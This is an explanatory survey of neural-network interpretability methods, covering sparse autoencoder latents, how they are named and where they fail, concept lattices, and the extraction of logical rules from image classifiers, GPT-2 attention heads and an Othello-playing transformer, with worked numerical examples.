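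Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on for only one context, the network predicts that context's word perfectly and otherwise gives the other three words equal probability. Its average loss, the error that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two contexts, the network always splits its prediction equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition, so finding such a neuron does not prove that a layer has hidden directions.

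### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the representations that a layer produces. It has many units, called latents, often several times as many as the layer has neurons. Write h for the representation f(x). The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a score for each latent i and sets negative scores to zero:

sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

uᵢ = max(sᵢ, 0)

The second step is called ReLU, and its result uᵢ is the latent's activation. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the representation from the activations and one direction d per latent:

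ĥ = c + u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + u_N d_N

Training adjusts all the weights w, d, b and c to reduce the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with total activation, so the loss is lowest when a few latents rebuild h and the rest stay at zero. Each decoder direction must have length 1, as Barez and colleagues explain. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

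The encoder and decoder have separate weights because the best weights for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). Using (1, 0) as the weights for detecting "cat" gives 1 for both concepts. The weights (1, −1) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so they detect "cat" without interference from "happy".

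The penalty on activations also makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a latent has the matching direction. If the latent's activation is u, the loss is (1 − u)² + λu, which is lowest at u = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

A Top-K SAE avoids this by dropping the sparsity penalty. It keeps the K highest scores, provided they are positive, and sets all others to zero. This also changes what an atom means. Unlike in a ReLU SAE, whether a latent is active depends on other latents' scores as well as its own, so a latent with a clearly positive score can still be inactive.

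Bricken and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer. They chose this simple encoder partly because a stronger decoding algorithm might recover concepts that the network itself can't access.

### Naming a latent

Latents have no names after training, so researchers usually name each one, as they do neurons, after the inputs that activate it most strongly. They now often use a language model to do this. These inputs may be a small and untypical part of what the latent responds to. For example, a latent whose top twenty inputs are all "Monday" may also be weakly active on every word about schedules. The atom "this latent is above zero" is then much broader than its name. Raising the threshold until the name fits produces a different atom, which is false on many inputs where the latent is active.

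Zhang and colleagues tested latents' names on new inputs, using examples from each latent's whole active range. They studied 36 SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The inputs were the 168,964 purely alphabetic tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, each placed after a short prompt about first letters. For each latent, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 was given 30 tokens that activated it and 30 that did not. Claude then named the latent with a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b", or answered that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, Claude received only the rule and a held-out set of tokens, and picked the tokens that satisfied the rule.

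In a random sample of 150 latents, 79% received a rule, but only 26% had a rule that passed the test on new tokens, so about two-thirds of the rules failed. To pass, a rule needed a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating tokens that the rule accepts and the share of other tokens that it rejects, and guessing gives 0.5.

The figure does not apply to SAEs in general. Single-token inputs cannot reveal the pattern of a latent that follows the topic of a paragraph. On the other hand, held-out samples can make a broad rule look more accurate than it is, because they do not contain the two groups in their true proportions. For the latent that best covered words starting with b, a rule scored an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. (F1 is twice the number of tokens in both sets, divided by the sum of the sizes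 of the two sets.) The latent was also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox".

### What an AND of latents can separate

A latent may match a concept poorly for reasons other than a badly chosen name. Zhang and colleagues, who treat concepts as sets, prove when a latent and a concept can match exactly. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, which is a point in one dimension, a line in two, a plane in three, and so on. Whether it can separate one set from another depends on their convex hulls. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins.

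For a finite collection of inputs, one ReLU latent can separate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the members and the convex hull of the non-members do not meet. Several latents joined by AND can separate it exactly when the hull of the members contains no non-member. For each non-member, some flat boundary then separates it from the members, and the AND combines these boundaries. If a non-member lies inside the hull, no AND will work, because any latent that is active on all the members is also active throughout their hull.

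Suppose the representation is a single number, the size of an object from 1 to 9. "Large" (7 to 9) needs one latent, with the score size − 6.5. "Medium" (4 to 6) can't be captured by one latent, because the other sizes lie on both sides of it and their convex hull, from 1 to 9, contains it. It can be captured by two, "size above 3.5" AND "size below 6.5". Neither latent alone stands for "medium", and each would look polysemantic to someone who had words only for small, medium and large.

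No AND of ReLU latents can express "not medium", which covers sizes 1 to 3 and 7 to 9, because any AND that includes those sizes also includes 4, 5 and 6. The concept needs an OR, "size below 3.5 OR size above 6.5", or the negation of the rule for "medium".

The limit comes from the representation rather than the concept. If the network also computed (size − 5)² as a second number, one latent with the score (size − 5)² − 2.5 would separate "not medium". A Top-K SAE can separate it even with size alone. With K = 2 and three latents that have the scores 1, size − 2.5 and 7.5 − size, the constant latent is among the top two at every size except 4, 5 and 6, where both others score higher.

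These theorems establish which latents could exist, but training may not find them. In a two-dimensional test with artificial clusters, the best ReLU latent for a cluster surrounded by others reached an F1 of 0.41, while an AND of seven latents reached 0.89. Zhang and colleagues also tested ten classes of photos and five star ratings of reviews. Among ReLU SAEs, an AND of several latents worked best for 13 of these 15 concepts. Across both types of SAE, a single Top-K latent worked best for 12. On the photos, even the best combinations reached only 0.90 for Top-K and 0.75 for ReLU. A linear classifier trained with the labels reached 0.998 on its own training data, so the latents missed some information that was present in linear form.

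### A lattice of shared inputs

Once an SAE is trained, its latents are fixed, and one can ask which sets of inputs they are able to tell apart. An invented SAE with three latents and four inputs is enough to show the method:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | active | active | – |
| penguin | active | – | active |
| bat | – | active | – |
| trout | – | – | active |

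Any set of inputs leads to a formal concept in two steps. The first step lists the latents that are active on all the inputs, and the second collects every input that activates all of those latents. The resulting pair of inputs and latents is a formal concept, and it is stable because repeating the steps gives the same pair. For sparrow and penguin, the first step gives latent 1 and the second gives sparrow and penguin again. For bat alone, the first step gives latent 2 and the second gives sparrow and bat, so no AND of these latents can pick out the bat alone.

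The formal concepts form a concept lattice when they are ordered by which set of inputs contains which. The concept {sparrow}, with latents 1 and 2, sits below both {sparrow, penguin} and {sparrow, bat}, which a person might call "birds" and "things that fly". A concept in the lattice can have two parents, unlike a category in a tree.

The exact method is too strict for noisy real activations because it excludes any latent that misses even one member of a concept. Zhang and colleagues therefore assigned each human concept the smallest latent that was active on at least 70% of its members. Across the 26 letters and 36 SAEs, this latent matched the letter well in only 5% of cases. The assigned latents also mostly failed to preserve human hierarchies. For example, every token that starts with "tw" starts with "t", but in one SAE the smallest latent covering "tw" was the one for "w". Of 58,104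 such nested pairs, 0.8% kept their order, 39% were assigned the same latent for both concepts, and most of the rest had unrelated latents or no usable latent for the broader concept.

Relations between latents were easier to put into words, at least when the broader latent in a pair was specific. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay below a latent for news media. When the broader latent was active on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the tested pairs were related as a kind and its category, compared with only 3% when it was active on over 10%. Of all latents with a broader one above them, 87% had one that was active on over 10% of tokens.

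The lattice also helps identify combinations of latents to examine. Among 120 pairs of latents that were often active together, a written rule described the overlap well (an F1 above 0.7) in 31%. For example, in one pair, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs of sorting, and both were active on verbs meaning add, insert, attach or delete. Rules for the tokens that activated only one latent of a pair did no better than chance. So an expression like "latent A AND NOT latent B" can be well defined without having a meaning that anyone can state.

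### Splitting and absorption

The atoms also change with the size of the SAE. In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on "bank" in every sense, which may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. That split is useful, but others only break a latent into fragments. For a typical letter, Zhang and colleagues found 579 latents in a Top-K SAE with about 65,000 latents that fell mostly within the range of a single latent in an SAE with about 4,000. Together they covered 75% of that range. A rule that needed one atom from the smaller SAE would need an OR of hundreds from the larger one. Peng and colleagues predict that broad latents return in still larger SAEs.

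In feature absorption, a narrow latent activates in place of a broad one on some inputs that fit the broad latent's name. A latent for "starts with S" may be inactive on the word "short" because a latent for that word is active instead. Training favors this because using one latent can reduce the sparsity penalty. Suppose the representation of "short" is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the initial S and one for the word, each with strength 1. Two latents with activations of 1 reconstruct it with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with an activation of √2 and a penalty of only 1.41λ. In a Top-K SAE, using the single latent frees one of the K active latents for another feature. The atom "starts with S" is then false for "short", even though the network's representation still contains the S direction.

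In practice, the narrow concept usually overlaps only partly with the broad one, rather than lying inside it. In one Top-K SAE, the latent for tokens starting with s missed 682 such tokens in the test set, and a single other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responded to the letters "st" anywhere, including in "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with s. Adding it to the rule with an OR would recover these missed tokens but also include many wrong ones. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents that Zhang and colleagues examined lay inside the broad latent it replaced.

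Absorption becomes rarer when more latents can be active at once, but the main latent for a letter also becomes less specific to that letter. In the Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the share of a letter's tokens that activated only narrower latents fell from 35% at K = 40 to 4% at K = 160 and zero at K = 640. At K = 640, however, the main latent for a letter was active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

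## How are atoms combined into rules that reproduce a classifier's decisions?

Finding and naming atoms does not explain how they combine to produce an output. Researchers were already studying this problem in the 1990s, long before sparse autoencoders. Networks were small then, and the atoms were usually the yes-or-no inputs themselves, such as whether a patient has a fever. Geng and colleagues distinguish between that period's decompositional methods, which derive rules from a network's weights, and its pedagogical methods, which use only the network's outputs.

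### Rules from weights and rules from queries

Suppose a neuron is active when the weighted sum of five yes-or-no inputs reaches 3.5, and the weights are 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1. Its rule can be found by trying every combination of input values and keeping those whose sum reaches 3.5, but this soon becomes impractical because each extra input doubles the number of combinations.

In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a shortcut that groups similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average. In this example, that gives three weights of 2 and two of 0. The method then removes the groups that make no difference and retrains the network. One true input contributes 2, which is too little, but two contribute 4, which is enough, so the rule is "at least 2 of the first 3 inputs are true".

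Towell and Shavlik used the name "M-of-N" for rules that require at least M of N conditions to hold. These rules suit neurons because a neuron adds up evidence, which is awkward to express with AND and OR. Written that way, "at least 2 of 3" takes three clauses and "at least 5 of 10" takes 252. According to Geng and colleagues, the shortcut reduces the computation needed for the search from exponential to roughly cubic.

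A few years later, Mark Craven and Shavlik used a pedagogical approach in TREPAN, which grows a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a class, and TREPAN's questions can be M-of-N tests. Ordinary tree learners run short of data in the lower branches because every question splits the training examples. TREPAN generates new examples that fit the answers leading to a branch and labels them with the network's outputs.

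TREPAN works with any classifier, but its questions are about input features. Such questions are ideal for a table of symptoms, but the input features of a photo are single pixels, and a reader learns almost nothing from questions about their brightness.

### Why layer-by-layer rewriting did not scale

A decompositional method must work in stages when a network has several layers. It derives rules for the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then rules for each neuron in that layer in terms of the layer before. It substitutes the second set into the first and continues until the rules contain only inputs.

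Suppose the output's rule has three clauses of three atoms each, and every atom has a rule of the same size one layer down. Substituting those rules into one clause and multiplying out gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 clauses, so the output now has 81 clauses with up to nine atoms each. Another layer turns each of these into 3⁹ = 19,683 clauses, about 1.6 million in total. Simplification removes many of them, but the number grows again with every layer.

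Geng and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried DeepRED, a rewriting method from 2016, on a digit classifier with four layers of 256 neurons. The program aborted every time. DeepRED's published test had used a network with 15 hidden neurons. ECLAIRE, a newer rewriting method, finished on the small MAGIC benchmark, but took 240 seconds and produced 392 clauses on average. Another newer method, CGXPLAIN, produced only 7.4 clauses, so rewriting does not always produce a long rule.

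Very small networks can still be translated closely into logic. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) converts networks with a single layer of ReLU neurons into logic trees. For each set of active neurons, such a network computes one weighted sum, and the method translates the weights of each sum separately. However, the network needs a separate input for every combination of present and absent attributes, so ten attributes require 1,024 inputs and thirty require more than a billion.

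### NeuroLogic: one hidden layer at a time

NeuroLogic, the method behind the purity criterion, avoids rewriting by taking its atoms from a single hidden layer. The first version, from January 2025, begins with neurons that are active on at least 95% of the inputs of exactly one class. It then selects the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to them, measuring contribution as weight times activation, averaged over the class. Thresholds turn the selected neurons into predicates.

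Every input of the class now gives a pattern of trues and falses. In an example from Geng and colleagues, five inputs give the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101. Each distinct pattern becomes a clause, with NOT wherever the pattern has a 0:

(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ p₄) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ ¬p₄) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ ¬p₃ ∧ p₄)

This simplifies to p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ (p₃ ∨ p₄). The formula records which patterns occurred in the class, so this step does not rule out another class producing the same patterns.

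The method works neatly on the iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The network had two hidden layers of 12 neurons, and its rules were

- P₃ ∧ P₁₀ ∧ P₁₁ → setosa
- P₅ ∧ P₆ ∧ P₉ → virginica
- ¬(P₃ ∨ P₄ ∨ P₈ ∨ P₁₀ ∨ P₁₁) → versicolor

The network had no neurons typical of versicolor, so the third rule recognizes that species by the absence of other predicates. For each species, the rules gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the network. Because these predicates come from the first hidden layer, each is a threshold on a weighted sum of the four measurements. Geng and colleagues could therefore translate the rules back into measurements, and the setosa rule became a single upper limit on petal length.

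Handwritten digits were much harder. For the four-layer classifier on which DeepRED had failed, NeuroLogic selected about 18 predicates per digit and produced an average of 1,636.5 clauses per digit, even after Geng and colleagues had dropped patterns with fewer than three true predicates. That is about one clause for every four of the 60,000 training images. The rules classify an image as a given digit only if it matches a clause for that digit and none for any other. On new images they were right 89.38% of the time, compared with 97.64% for the network. The patterns clearly recur, since new images match them, but a formula this long is closer to a lookup table than to an explanation.

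The largest test used ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos in 1,000 classes. With 15 predicates and an average of 236 clauses per class, the rules were 71.27% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the network. To link a predicate to part of a photo, Geng and colleagues masked the region where the neuron responded most and checked whether the predicate turned false. They compared these regions across many photos and named the shared feature. This gave readable rules such as "nose AND ears AND legs → English springer", a breed of dog.

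All 892 springer photos satisfied that rule, and 779 of 904 garbage truck photos satisfied "tires AND truck body AND truck head". These counts measure how often photos of a class have the atoms in its rule, but the rule states the converse, that a photo with those atoms belongs to the class. Taken literally, the springer rule is false, since nearly every dog has a nose, ears and legs. If the predicates do separate springers from other dogs, they must respond to something more specific than their names suggest. The names are also uncertain because Geng and colleagues describe predicate 1196 as responding to a garbage truck's surroundings in one passage and to its body in another.

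### What the conference version changes

Geng and colleagues revised NeuroLogic for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, so that it also works on transformers, the design behind most language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to move information between words, in amounts that depend on the input. A neuron at one word therefore has no fixed weight to a neuron at another, which is a problem for a method that ranks neurons by weight times activation. The revised method instead computes each neuron's purity for every class and keeps the highest-ranking neurons in a layer the user chooses.

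It also passes the collected patterns to a decision-tree learner, which looks for a shorter rule that separates the classes. On MAGIC, this produced six clauses in 17 seconds, with an average of 3.6 conditions each. On XOR, an artificial task whose answer depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, the rules agreed with the network on 90.3% of inputs, compared with 92.4% for CGXPLAIN's rules.

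The transformer in the tests was DistilBERT, a six-layer language model, which classified about 5,000 Twitter posts as anger, joy, optimism or sadness. The masking test used to name the predicates requires a list of keywords and sentence patterns from the user, so it can find only causes on that list.

### VisionLogic: counting instead of matching

*VISIONLOGIC* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, introduces a related method for image classifiers and applies it to four networks trained on ImageNet. The method takes its predicates from the neurons that feed directly into the class scores. Where activations can be negative, each neuron supplies two predicates, one for high values and one for low values.

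Suppose three photos of a class give the patterns 011, 110 and 101. VisionLogic writes down only the true predicates, so its formula is

(p₂ ∧ p₃) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₃).

This formula means "at least 2 of 3", the same kind of rule that Towell and Shavlik extracted from weights. If it included a NOT for every 0, as in NeuroLogic, it would mean "exactly 2 of 3" and would reject a photo on which all three predicates are true. Leaving out the negations makes more sense if each predicate is evidence for the class, since additional evidence should not count against it.

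The rules for real networks are far longer:

| Network | Predicates per image | Predicates per class | Images covered | Agreement with network | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9.49 | 567.40 | 83.48% | 62.21% | 57.83% | 80.86% |
| ConvNet | 33.75 | 825.34 | 83.77% | 72.10% | 67.30% | 83.76% |
| ViT | 42.63 | 1,077.11 | 80.48% | 70.46% | 64.95% | 81.07% |
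| Swin | 53.58 | 1,226.54 | 88.64% | 69.67% | 64.56% | 81.47% |

ResNet and ConvNet are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut a photo into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. For Swin, the rule for an average class mentions about 80% of the 1,536 possible predicates, and it is unclear whether anyone can understand a rule that long. Even the best rules, those for ConvNet, are about 16 percentage points less accurate than the network itself.

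If these formulas were applied literally, a photo would often match no class or several. To match a typical Swin clause, a photo must satisfy every one of its fifty or so predicates. Classes also share predicates. Predicate 489 in the ResNet, for example, responds to beaks and appears in the explanations for jays, vultures and kites. One photo may therefore satisfy the formulas of several birds, and the formulas alone provide no way to choose between them.

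VisionLogic therefore ranks the predicates of each class, scores the class based on which of them are true, and picks the class with the highest score. It can also use the scores to list the five most likely classes, and for ConvNet that list contained the right class 81.45% of the time. But this means VisionLogic classifies photos by a kind of weighted vote, which is closer to the sum inside the network than to the printed formula.

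The predicates in a rule are better understood as votes for a class than as conditions that imply it, as a photo of a jay illustrates. The ResNet's explanation for the photo was p₆₆₉ ∧ p₈₄₄ ∧ p₄₈₉ → jay. After Geng and colleagues added random noise, all three predicates were still true, but many new ones became true and the network's output changed to "badger". The three predicates were enough only while no other class had stronger support. Across 1,000 photos that the ResNet misclassified because of noise, they attributed 921 errors to new predicates and 79 to the loss of old ones. When they instead made tiny changes computed to mislead the network, they attributed more errors to lost predicates in ViT (653 of 1,000) than in the ResNet (377 of 1,000).

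### Tying a predicate to a region

VisionLogic also connects each predicate to the photo by intervention. It replaces a region with noise and runs the network again. If the predicate turns false, something in that region was keeping it true. If the predicate stays true, the program tries other or larger regions.

Some predicates turned false when the noise covered one part, such as a fox's ears. Others turned false only when it covered a whole church or a whole squirrel, and these tended to rank first for their class. Predicate 1878 responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular, which is similar to the V shape proposed for the cat-and-car neuron. A predicate for a squirrel's tail turned false when the tail was moved within the photo, so "tail" was at best part of the right description.

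A later version of the paper replaces noise with a strong blur and measures how informative the test is. For the ResNet, the program found a region that, when blurred, switched the predicate off in 116 of 129 cases (89.9%). A control search, which tried the same number of randomly placed rectangles of similar size, succeeded in 105 (81.4%). The program's regions typically covered 46.3% of the photo, and the random search's 60.7%. Blurring half a photo is likely to disturb many predicates, so a successful test is weak evidence of which object in the region mattered. For ViT, the regions were smaller, typically 24% of the photo, and the program succeeded in 274 of 276 cases.

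### Explaining a single decision

Rules for a whole class must cover every way an input can belong to it, which is one reason they grow so long. An explanation of a single decision can be much shorter. *FocaLogic* (2026) finds the image regions that determine one prediction and writes a logical expression over them.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the model's output when all other concepts are erased from the representation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the output. A set is minimal if every concept in it is needed to produce that effect.

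Suppose a classifier outputs "bird" only when both a beak and claws are present. For a photo with both, the abductive explanation is {beak, claws}, while {beak} and {claws} are each a contrastive explanation. Now suppose it outputs "bird" when at least two of beak, claws and feathers are present, and the photo has all three. Any two form an abductive explanation. They also form a contrastive one, because erasing a single concept leaves the other two, which are still enough for "bird". A ranking of concepts by importance could look the same for both classifiers.

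The later version of VisionLogic also looks for a small sufficient set, though it does not guarantee the smallest. It sorts the neurons by how much they add to the predicted class's score, then adds their contributions to all class scores one neuron at a time until the predicted class has the highest score. Suppose a "fur" neuron adds 5 to the score for fox and 6 to the score for wolf, and a "red coat" neuron adds 4 to fox and 1 to wolf. After fur is added, wolf leads 6 to 5. After red coat is added, fox leads 9 to 7, so the explanation contains both neurons. Red coat alone would have been sufficient, since it puts fox ahead 4 to 1, and the fur neuron favors wolf.

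Geng and colleagues found that these sets were small, with a median of one neuron per photo for the ResNet, three for ViT, four for ConvNeXt and seven for Swin. Many predicates were often true without being selected. In one ViT class, a predicate was true in 78.1% of photos, but its neuron was selected in only 10.0%. A rule built from every predicate that tends to be true for a class would therefore include many that the network rarely needs. The sets describe only the network's last step, because even when one ResNet neuron is enough for the final sum, its value depends on all the earlier layers.

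### Rules that make the decision

All these rules describe the network's decisions, but the network does not use them to decide. *ERIC (2020)*, for instance, approximates several layers of a convolutional network with a logic program, and in its best case accuracy falls by 10% on average. Longer programs approximate the network more closely but are harder to read.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, let a logic program make the decision instead. They replaced the final layer of a vision transformer with a layer of 128 neurons whose activations lie between 0 and 1. Training encourages photos of the same class to produce similar activations, few neurons to be active at once, and each activation z to be close to 0 or 1. It pushes activations towards 0 or 1 by penalizing the entropy −z ln z − (1 − z) ln(1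 − z), which is 0.69 at z = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. Rounding the activations after training therefore loses little information.

The rounded activations form a table with one row per photo and one column per neuron. A program called FOLD-SE-M uses this table to learn rules with exceptions, of the form "it flies if it is a bird and not a penguin". The network isn't trained on labeled concepts, so Padalkar and Gupta name each neuron afterwards by comparing the regions it responds to with labeled objects.

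For photos of bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules were enough for an accuracy of 99%. The computer tries them in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If "bed" is true, the photo shows a bedroom.
2. If "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is not true, it shows a bathroom.
3. If "refrigerator" is true, it shows a kitchen.

The second rule makes sense only after the first has failed. It classifies a room as a bathroom if it has neither a bed nor kitchen equipment, without checking for a bath or a toilet, so a photo of an empty garage might well satisfy it. The names are also less reliable than they look. The "bed" neuron responded consistently to beds, but Padalkar and Gupta found no clear concept for the other two.

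The program produces the classifier's output, so their answers always match, whereas VisionLogic's rules give a different answer from ConvNet on 28% of photos. Editing a rule therefore changes how photos are classified. This guarantee covers only the step from the 128 neurons to the answer. The neurons' names may still be wrong, and the program does not explain how the transformer computes their activations. It also does not explain the original vision transformer, because Padalkar and Gupta trained a different model.

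Across seven datasets, the new model had an average accuracy of 98%, compared with 92.86% for a standard vision transformer. Half of the gain came from a single dataset with ten kinds of scenes, where accuracy rose from 76% to 94%. The average gain on the other six was 3 points, though accuracy on traffic signs fell by 1 point. The comparison changes both the training objective and the final classifier, so we can't tell from it whether logic caused the improvement. Training that groups photos by class might have helped an ordinary final layer just as much.

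The same training probably also explains why the rules are so short. The datasets had an average of 9.9 classes, and the programs used an average of 10.3 different predicates, about one per class. When a single neuron already separates bedrooms from other rooms, the rule "if this neuron is active, the photo shows a bedroom" adds little, because the network has done nearly all the classification before the rule is applied.

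## What rules and relations can be read out of a language model?

A language model chooses its next token from tens of thousands of candidates, so a complete set of rules for its output, of the kind written for image classifiers, would be too long to be practical. Researchers instead write rules for parts of the model. The "if" part of each rule refers to latents or facts about the text, and the "then" part is the activity of one latent deeper in the network.

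### Multiplying out attention

A transformer keeps one representation for each token of a text, and an attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The head multiplies each representation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At each token, it compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output at that token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

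Earlier studies of latents mostly took the attention weights in a given text as they were and explained only what passed through them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, explain the weights as well. They write each representation as a sum of SAE latents, where latent j has activation u_j and direction d_j. Multiplying out the query and the key turns the score between a token t and an earlier token i into a sum over pairs of latents:

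score(t, i) = sum over all pairs (q, k) of u_q(t) × u_k(i) × A(q, k)

A(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, q is a latent at the later token and k a latent at the earlier one. A(q, k) depends only on the model's weights and the latents' directions, so it is the same for every text.

A second SAE, trained on the head's output, supplies the latent that the rule is meant to explain. If w is the encoder vector of this output latent and W_V is the value matrix, then

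V(k) = (W_V d_k) · w

measures how much k raises or lowers the output latent when it receives attention.

In a skip-gram rule, a later token attends to an earlier one, and the earlier one raises an output latent. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, "Canadian city … speak" promotes "English" because the latent for "speak" attends to Canadian cities, which raise the output latent for "English". In an absence rule, the later token also attends to the earlier one, but the earlier one lowers the output latent, as when "Montreal … speak" suppresses "English". Counting rules arise when skip-gram and absence rules compete, because the attention weights add up to 1 and each mention of a city takes a share of them.

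Some invented numbers illustrate all three. Every Canadian city except Montreal has an attention score of 2 with "speak" and a value score of 1. Montreal's scores are 3 and −0.2. The text also contains four other tokens, for which both scores are 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the attention score, so if Vancouver is the only city in the text, it gets a weight of e²/(4 + e²) = 0.65.

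| Cities mentioned before "speak" | Total for "English" |
|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.65 |
| Vancouver, Montreal | 0.11 |
| Vancouver, Toronto, Montreal | 0.28 |
| Vancouver, Toronto, Calgary, Montreal | 0.39 |

If the output latent's activation threshold is 0.3, Vancouver activates it, adding Montreal switches it off, and it takes three other cities to outweigh Montreal. Most of Montreal's effect comes from taking attention away from Vancouver. Even if Montreal's value score were zero, it would reduce the total from 0.65 to 0.23.

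### What the rules capture in GPT-2

Friedman and colleagues tested such rules on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The input SAE had 24,576 latents, which form about 600 million pairs. For each output latent, they kept the 100 key latents with the highest value scores. For each of these key latents, they kept the 100 query latents with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts.

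For 100 output latents sampled per head, the top-ranked pairs were used to predict whether each latent was active. Around 100 skip-gram rules, joined by OR, described a majority of the latents well. For one latent in the first layer, the single pattern "If … then" explained most of its activity. Another latent, active in texts about cars, needed a longer list of patterns such as "vehicle … cruise" and "truck … seat".

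The fit was worse in later layers, and latents there needed more rules. Rules for later layers are also harder to read because their atoms are latents, which need names of their own. In the first layer, the atoms are words because each input representation belongs to a particular token.

As in the test by Tigges and colleagues, the inactive examples were random passages, few of which would contain the pattern, so an overly broad rule scored only slightly worse. Absence rules describe some of the exceptions that such a test would miss. One first-layer latent is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", unless the text also contains "twitter". The "com" token has an attention score of 0.079 with "://" and 0.097 with "twitter". Their value scores are 0.119 and −0.007, so "twitter" barely lowers the latent directly and acts mostly by drawing attention away from "://", as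 Montreal did. Someone who looked only at the latent's strongest examples would see ordinary web addresses and have no reason to think of Twitter.

For each output latent, Friedman and colleagues took the best pair and checked whether another key attracted more attention and had a negative value score. They found such a distractor for most latents across all layers. In the first layer, the share was over a fourth according to their abstract and over a third according to their introduction. As predicted, adding a distracting word to the start of a passage lowered the latent's average activation, and adding more copies lowered it further. In ordinary text, however, only 5% to 25% of the passages that contained a skip-gram pattern also contained its distractor.

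The evidence for counting is much weaker. It consists of isolated examples, such as a latent that tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. The method could also miss other kinds of rules, because it assumes that the same latent attracts the attention and supplies the value. For example, a head that attends to the previous token and outputs whether it is an adjective would use one latent for position to direct attention and another for meaning as the value.

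### A game with a known vocabulary

With GPT-2, a rule may fail because nobody thought of the right atom. This is less likely with board games, because the rules of the game determine which facts could matter. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a UCLA master's thesis, studies a six-layer transformer trained on 5.7 million random games of Othello on a six-by-six board. In Othello, players take turns placing pieces and flip lines of enemy pieces caught between their own. The network was given only lists of moves, yet 99.62% of the moves it ranked highest were legal.

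Zhang trained two kinds of dictionary for each layer, an SAE on the layer's output and a transcoder. The transcoder has the same structure but learns to imitate what the layer's neurons compute instead of copying a representation. Replacing the original numbers with either dictionary's version kept accuracy at 99.3% or above.

Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each latent. The tree could ask about 700 yes-or-no statements, such as "position 8 holds an opponent's piece" or "nobody has played position 19". It could ask up to ten questions in a row, but Zhang chose the shallowest tree that reached an F1 of 0.99 if there was one. The table shows how many latents had a tree with an F1 above 0.99:

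| Layer | Transcoder latents | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| Second | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| Third | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| Fifth | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| Sixth | 1.8% | 6.8% |

Many of the clean rules concern the history of the game. One first-layer latent is active as long as nobody has played position 27 or 22. A second-layer latent detects endgames, with the approximate rule "at least 28 pieces on the board AND fewer than 3 legal moves". In the later layers, the network must compute which moves are legal, which requires checking for lines of enemy pieces in up to eight directions.

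As with the rule for words starting with b, balanced examples may make these rules look more accurate than they are. If a latent is active at 1% of positions in real games, a rule that accepts all of those positions and 1% of the others has an F1 of 0.995 on Zhang's balanced data but only 0.67 in real games.

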